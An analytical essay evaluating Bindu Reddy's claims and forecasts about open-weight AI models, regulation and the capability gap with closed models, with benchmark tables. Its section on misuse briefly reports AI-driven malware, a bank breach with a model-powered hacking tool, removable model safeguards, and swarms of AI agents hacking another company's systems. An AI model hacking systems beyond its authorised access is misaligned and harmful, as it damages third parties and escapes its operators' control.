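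Some early arguments for secrecy had exactly this form. Willison (2024) quoted an email from OpenAI's first years in which its co-founder Ilya Sutskever considered a "hard takeoff", a sudden and rapid rise in an AI's abilities. Sutskever wrote that if safe AI proved harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. This is a serious safety argument, and the harmlessness of GPT-3 doesn't count against it. His argument for openness was fairly cynical. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short term, if only to help with recruitment.

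Reddy's argument gets stronger if free models keep reaching the levels that people warned about and no harm follows. Cybersecurity is now the best test of this. In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI developer reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's American developer had judged that model too dangerous for general release. The developer that made the report builds closed models, so it has an interest in saying this, but the US standards agency NIST also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. The committee adds that anyone can remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

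### Misuse of open and closed models

The claim of "no danger whatsoever" is already false. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LameHug, a malicious program that attackers had emailed to Ukrainian officials. The program used an open-weight Qwen model to generate commands for searching infected computers. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Citing public reports, the House committees said that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had already reported that offenders were using openly available image generators to make sexual abuse images of children.

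Not all of these cases depended on openness. LameHug used Qwen through a service on Hugging Face, which could have blocked its access, much as OpenAI can block a customer. Open weights matter when an attacker runs the model privately, because then nobody else can monitor or stop it.

Closed models have caused trouble too. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) mentions that swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked another company's systems in July 2026. It also cites an Anthropic report on criminals and state-backed groups that had used the company's models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. These incidents count against the claim that AI has been harmless, but they give no reason to prefer closed models.

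The programmer antirez argues that, if anything, it points the other way. He believes that AI may soon be very dangerous but considers open-weight models the mildest of the risks. He thinks the first serious incident will probably happen inside a leading lab, while staff are testing a new model whose power they have misjudged. The July hack fits that prediction well.

Misuse of open-weight models is likely to be undercounted, though. Anthropic could write its report because it can see what its customers do, but nobody holds such records for a model on a criminal's own computer. The short list of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that open-weight models are safe.

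According to KDnuggets, Reddy accepts that AI carries some risks, including deepfakes, misinformation and biased algorithms, but believes large corporations have strong incentives to fix them, to protect their market position and avoid a backlash. This argument fits badly with Reddy's support for open models. The incentive works best on a company that still controls its model and can lose customers over it. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot repair every copy, and individuals who use those copies to make deepfakes don't face the same commercial pressure.

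Distrusting the labs' warnings doesn't necessarily lead to Reddy's conclusion. Barrett also advises readers not to take AI chief executives' apocalyptic talk at face value, and treats it as misdirection. But Barrett also dismisses "the China canard" in the piece's title, while Reddy's case for urgency depends on China.

### India's approval rule and the H-1B fee

Reddy responded to particular government decisions in two popular posts. On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent technology companies an advisory on AI. It told platforms to get the government's permission before offering "under-tested and unreliable" AI, to prevent bias and threats to elections, and to report back within 15 days. The advisory followed a row over an answer Google's Gemini had given about whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, is a fascist. The government had told parliament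 in April 2023 that it was not considering a law on AI, and the advisory "jolted the industry", in the words of the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

On 3 March, Reddy posted "India just kissed its future goodbye!" and wrote that every company deploying a generative AI model now needed approval, even for a "7b open source model" (one with seven billion parameters). In the rest of the thread, which The Wire quoted, Reddy predicted forms in triplicate and "a dozen hoops to jump through", and argued that "this is how monopolies thrive".

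This overstated the rule, though the ministry's vague wording made the mistake easy to make. The permission requirement applied to under-tested and unreliable models, but *India's Nimble AI Approach*, from the Singapore-based South Asia institute ISAS, pointed out that the ministry did not properly define those words. It also noted that the advisory was not legislation and left the penalty for ignoring it unclear. On 4 March, within a day of Reddy's post, the junior minister Rajeev Chandrasekhar said that the advisory covered only "significant platforms" and not start-ups, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*. On that reading, the burden fell on the largest companies, the opposite of what Reddy feared.

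On 15 March the ministry withdrew the approval requirement and returned responsibility to the companies. The rule had lasted two weeks, so nobody can say whether it would have done the damage Reddy predicted. The withdrawal followed complaints from Reddy and other critics, including the head of the AI search company Perplexity. Reddy attacked the rule as bureaucracy but did not raise what seems the more serious objection, that the government was asking to approve AI models shortly before an election, when it had just threatened Google over an answer about its own leader.

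On 19 September 2025, Reddy wrote "US TECH DOMINANCE TAKES A MASSIVE HIT". President Trump had just announced a $100,000 fee for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled foreign workers. She described the fee as "per year" and said it would also apply to foreign graduates of American universities. The post had 1.3 million views, according to SuperX.

Reddy's "per year" was a reasonable reading, because the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had described the fee as annual that same day. The next day the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that it was a one-time charge on new petitions. In October the immigration service exempted most people already in the country who were changing to an H-1B from another status, including many graduates on student visas. Both of Reddy's details were therefore wrong, but a one-time fee of $100,000 is still a heavy charge on hiring from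 abroad, so the complaint keeps some of its force. Reddy also predicted that the United States would lose its dominance in technology "to India and China", though eighteen months earlier Reddy had said that India was giving up its future.

### Laws on which no posts have turned up

No dated posts by Reddy have turned up that discuss California's SB 1047, the EU's AI Act or the threat to ban Chinese open models, or that use the word "doomers". SuperX's record ends in April 2026, before the ban threat became news in July and before members of Congress introduced AI bills that autumn. Axios reported in July that officials were reviving the idea of a ban after the release of Kimi K3. Zhang (2026), in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, relayed that story for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Reddy may well have posted on all of these subjects.

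SB 1047 is the most unfortunate gap, because Reddy's objection to the Indian rule would not apply to it. Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, written in 2024 while the bill was before the legislature, gives its threshold as 10²⁶ training operations and a training cost of $100 million. A common estimate of a model's training operations is six times its parameters times its training tokens. Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on two trillion tokens, would have taken about 8.4 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/1,200 of the threshold, so the bill would not have applied to it.

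Opponents of SB 1047 had a better objection, which was that the developer of an open-weight model above the threshold might have been liable for harm from versions other people had modified. The developer could not have prevented that harm, and its safest response would have been to stop publishing large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

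## Forecasts about open models, automation and AGI

Most of Reddy's surviving posts comment on past events. Forecasts are rarer, and they need a fixed scoring standard because anyone who knows the outcome can usually make a loosely worded forecast fit it. A forecast counts as right, wrong or still open if it has a known wording, at least an approximate date, a deadline and an observable outcome. Otherwise it is too vague to score, unless the predicted event has plainly happened. Where Reddy gave a range of years, the deadline is the end of the range, which is the most generous reading.

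| Forecast | Made | Deadline | What would settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museums will display AI art | 2 July 2024 | None | An exhibition | Right, but already true |
| 2025 will be the year of AI agents | About the start of 2025 | End of 2025 | Unclear | Too vague |
| Organisations will deploy 50 to 500 agents | About the start of 2025 | None | An agreed way to count agents | Too vague |
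| College "will become obsolete" | 30 May 2025 | None | Unclear | Too vague |
| Blue-collar work will pay more than white-collar work | 30 May 2025 | None | Wage statistics | Too vague |
| There will be "100x more software than we need" | 30 May 2025 | None | Unclear | Too vague |
| Subscription software "will lose value over time" | 30 May 2025 | None | Depends on the kind of value | Too vague |
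| Open models will match "today's Opus 4.5" | Early 2026 | About the end of July 2026 | Scores on the same tests | Right |
| AI will automate most white-collar work | Early 2026 | End of 2028 | AI doing over half of that work | Still open |
| Robots will handle blue-collar work | Early 2026 | End of 2030 | Robots doing over half of that work | Still open |
| Agents will build and run whole software systems | By February 2026 | "Within months" | Unclear | Too vague |
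| AGI will arrive in under 18 months, or in decades | By February 2026 | None | An agreed definition of AGI | Too vague |

None of these twelve forecasts is wrong, but eight are too vague to be proved wrong. The forecast about museums, from a post in the SuperX record, was very likely to come true because the Museum of Modern Art in New York had already put an AI work by Refik Anadol on display in November 2022. No dated forecasts about Llama, DeepSeek or GPT-5 have been found.

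### Did open models match Opus 4.5?

In the GeekWire interview with White, Reddy said that in six months "we'll likely see" open models matching the performance of "today's Opus 4.5". The interview is undated, but it probably took place between 27 January 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, and 5 February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Reddy called Kimi K2.5 arguably the best open model "right now" and treated Opus 4.5 as Anthropic's top model. The six months would therefore end between 27 July and 5 August 2026.

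Reddy didn't say which test should decide the matter, so it is fairest to try several. The broadest is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates by combining many benchmarks into one score. Opus 4.5 scores 149.9 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released as an open-weight model on 20 April, scores 151.6, so by this measure the forecast came true in less than three months. It was also a rather easy forecast, because Epoch AI gives a range of 147.3 to 157.3 for Opus 4.5, and Kimi K2.5 was already within that margin of error when Reddy made it.

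Reddy valued Opus for long and complicated work, so tests of agents are more relevant. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) averaged scores from four benchmarks that cover software engineering, web research and other office tasks. Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 on this measure 4.8 months after Opus came out. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on 70 short hacking tasks. It did much worse on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. But GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, got as far as Opus 4.5 in that attack.

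All of these models came out before the deadline, so the forecast was right. The main reason for doubt is that developers can train their models on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post comparing 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, so a lag of eight to ten months means open models would have matched it between late July and late September 2026. The forecast might therefore have narrowly failed on private benchmarks.

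Reddy also told White that the world would have "1000x more agents" if Opus were cheaper, and that the cost of finishing a task was the most important benchmark of 2026. Performance like Opus 4.5's did become much cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, about one forty-fifth as much. The thousandfold increase can't be checked because there is no agreed count of the world's agents.

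### Matching a model is easier than closing the gap

Reddy made a stronger claim in the same interview, that "the gap is closing every month". The success of the Opus forecast doesn't support this claim, because Opus 4.5 was a fixed target, while the best models keep improving.

Someone could predict every month that open models will match "today's best" closed model within six months, and be right every time, without the gap ever narrowing. Suppose the best closed model improves by two points a month, roughly what Epoch AI's figures imply, and open models always reach a given score six months later. In January the best closed model scores 150 and the best open model 138. By July the best open model scores 150, so the January forecast was right, but the best closed model now scores 162 and the gap is still 12 points.

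Something similar happened in 2026. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for the best open-weight and closed models on three dates.

| Date | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 6.0 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 6.1 |
| 23 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | 7.8 |

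Between January and April, Moonshot's best model gained more than three points and overtook Opus 4.5, but its gap to the frontier didn't shrink. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the growth may not be real, but there is no sign that the gap is closing every month.

The gap in capability between open and closed models can grow even if open models stay the same number of months behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). When closed models manage 12-hour tasks, open models manage tasks of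 about seven hours, which is five hours less. If the lag stays the same until closed models manage 48-hour tasks, open models will manage tasks of about 28 hours, which is 20 hours less.

Mozilla, which supports open AI, also found that task length was growing faster for open models, doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in a little under a year. Such projections have a poor record. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* took its date from a trend line that showed the lag reaching zero that day. On that date, the best open-weight model was three months behind.

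### How far behind are open models now?

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, or about six months. An American company that uses open-weight models but avoids Chinese ones is therefore about three months further behind.

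Other measurements range from about two months to ten, partly because researchers use different dates to measure the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared. An average over several months, such as the four-month lag that Epoch AI reported in May, falls between the low on release day and the high just before the next release.

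How close Kimi K3.1 Pro looks to the frontier also depends on the index. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's other index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. On the index Raschka used, which keeps a common scale over time, it was level with Fable 5.1, and the newer Fable 5.2 had a clear lead by December.

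The lag is longer in some subjects than in others. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture. AISI's results suggest that the lag also depends on the length of the task, since GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven on the long simulated attack. AISI considers the second result weaker because it rests on fewer tests and because a model may stall from an inability to plan far ahead rather than a lack of hacking skill.

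All of these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 about 114 days after it finished training the underlying model. If Fable 5.1 had a similar delay, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be almost seven months behind what Anthropic had internally.

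Whether the lag has shrunk depends largely on the starting date. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, shows the lag peaking at almost ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and falling to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. But the LessWrong post found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Open models therefore appear to catch up much faster if the trend starts with V3 than if it starts with R1 a few weeks later. Epoch AI's own average grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, contrary to Reddy's forecast.

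Cloutier and colleagues make the best case that open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open models took about half as long in each new era to match its first closed model, with 8.5 months for reasoning models and 4.8 for agents. But the 4.8-month figure depends on treating Opus 4.5 as the first model of the agent era. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same benchmarks, and open models took six months to pass it. Cloutier and colleagues also don't fully trust their own scores. Kimi K3 may beat Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, much as Reddy went back to Opus after a day with Kimi.

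### Agents and office work

Reddy declared that 2025 would be the year of AI agents. There are good arguments for and against this. Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate that the company has since added more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue. But they write that most experts date the agent era from Opus 4.5, which came out in the last six weeks of the year. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks as missed Sam Altman's similar prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025. Whether Reddy was right depends on whether "the year of AI agents" means the year they became useful, popular or common at work.

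The prediction of 50 to 500 agents per organisation gives a numerical range, but it has no deadline and there is no agreed way to count agents. If 200 programmers at a company each use the same coding agent, the company could count one agent or 200. Abacus.AI has since written that Reddy's vision is beginning to take shape in 2026 and 2027, later than the year it was meant to describe.

KDnuggets reported in February 2026 that Reddy expected agents to design, test, monitor and repair complete software systems "within months". She didn't say what kind of system she meant. Mozilla credits Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, with completing about half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours. That is enough to build a small application, but an agent that runs a bank's payment system without help would need to be far more reliable.

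The most important forecast, from the GeekWire interview, is that AI will take over most office work sometime between 2026 and 2028. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, is a good test of progress towards this. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as design, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

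That score is more than a year old, and models have improved quickly since then. If the best score rose by three percentage points a month from there, it would pass 50% in early 2027, well before Reddy's deadline, but even that wouldn't fulfil the forecast. The projects have a clear brief and a finished product, while much office work consists of meetings, negotiation and deciding what to do. An agent with a score of 50% would also do about half of such projects inadequately, and someone would have to find out which ones.

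Adoption may take longer still. Reddy told White that the technology was ready and that the remaining question was how fast organisations could adapt. As evidence, Reddy cited Amazon and other companies removing layers of middle management. Companies also cut managers to save money or to undo earlier hiring, so layoffs alone don't show that AI has taken over the work. Automation can also happen without layoffs, since a company could automate half its tasks and give its staff other things to do. Checking the forecast would therefore require measuring which tasks people still perform, as well as how many people have jobs.

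The record of recent AI forecasts is a reason not to be too sceptical of Reddy's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had mostly expected slower progress. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Reddy's forecast about Opus 4.5 did better than that. If the same factor of one to three applied to the forecast about white-collar work, AI would automate most of that work between the end of 2028 and late 2034. This is a big assumption because the forecast covers a longer period.

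### Robots, wages and subscription software

Reddy forecasts that robots will be handling manual work "by 2027-2030". She doesn't say how much of it, so the table is based on the assumption that she means more than half. AI models have improved quickly at related reasoning, and the best score on the IKEA test rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. But in that test, models answer questions about photographs of half-built furniture, while a robot would also have to handle the parts.

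On 30 May 2025, Reddy posted that blue-collar work "will pay more than white collar". This could well happen if AI takes over office work first, because people would still need plumbers and electricians. Her later forecast, however, was that robots would be doing manual work by 2030 at the latest, about two years after AI had taken over most office work. A student who left college for a trade because of the May post might have only a few good years before robots took over that work too.

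In the same post, Reddy wrote that subscription software "will lose value over time". Value could mean software companies' share prices, the fees they charge or how useful customers find their products, and one of these can rise while another falls. The forecast suits Abacus.AI, which wants customers to replace such subscriptions with its agents. Reddy's prediction that college "will become obsolete" is also ambiguous, because enrolment could stay high long after degrees had stopped teaching anything useful.

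### AGI without a date

No prediction of when AGI will arrive has turned up on the account. The closest is a post of 25 December 2024 defending skilled immigration, in which Reddy warned that without immigrants' skills there would be "NO utopia, AGI, and AI-building-AI".

KDnuggets quotes Reddy as saying that AGI has not yet been achieved, and that some estimates put it "less than 18 months away" and others decades away. She describes other people's opinions accurately enough but doesn't say which she believes. One of the estimates would be right whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2050. By contrast, a forecaster who made many statements like "there is a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028" would look foolish if far more or far fewer than half of them came true.

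Even a precise date for AGI would be useless without a definition of the term. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same about GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Even with a chosen test, people could still disagree, because a model's score can depend on the software used to run it. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires an agent to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps.

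Abacus.AI expects intelligence to spread through organisations as many agents that know their data and automate daily tasks, rather than emerge from a research lab as a single superintelligence. On this view, AGI arrives gradually as companies install agents, so Abacus.AI could point to its own sales as progress towards it. The company doesn't say how many agents, or what share of work, would mean AGI had arrived.
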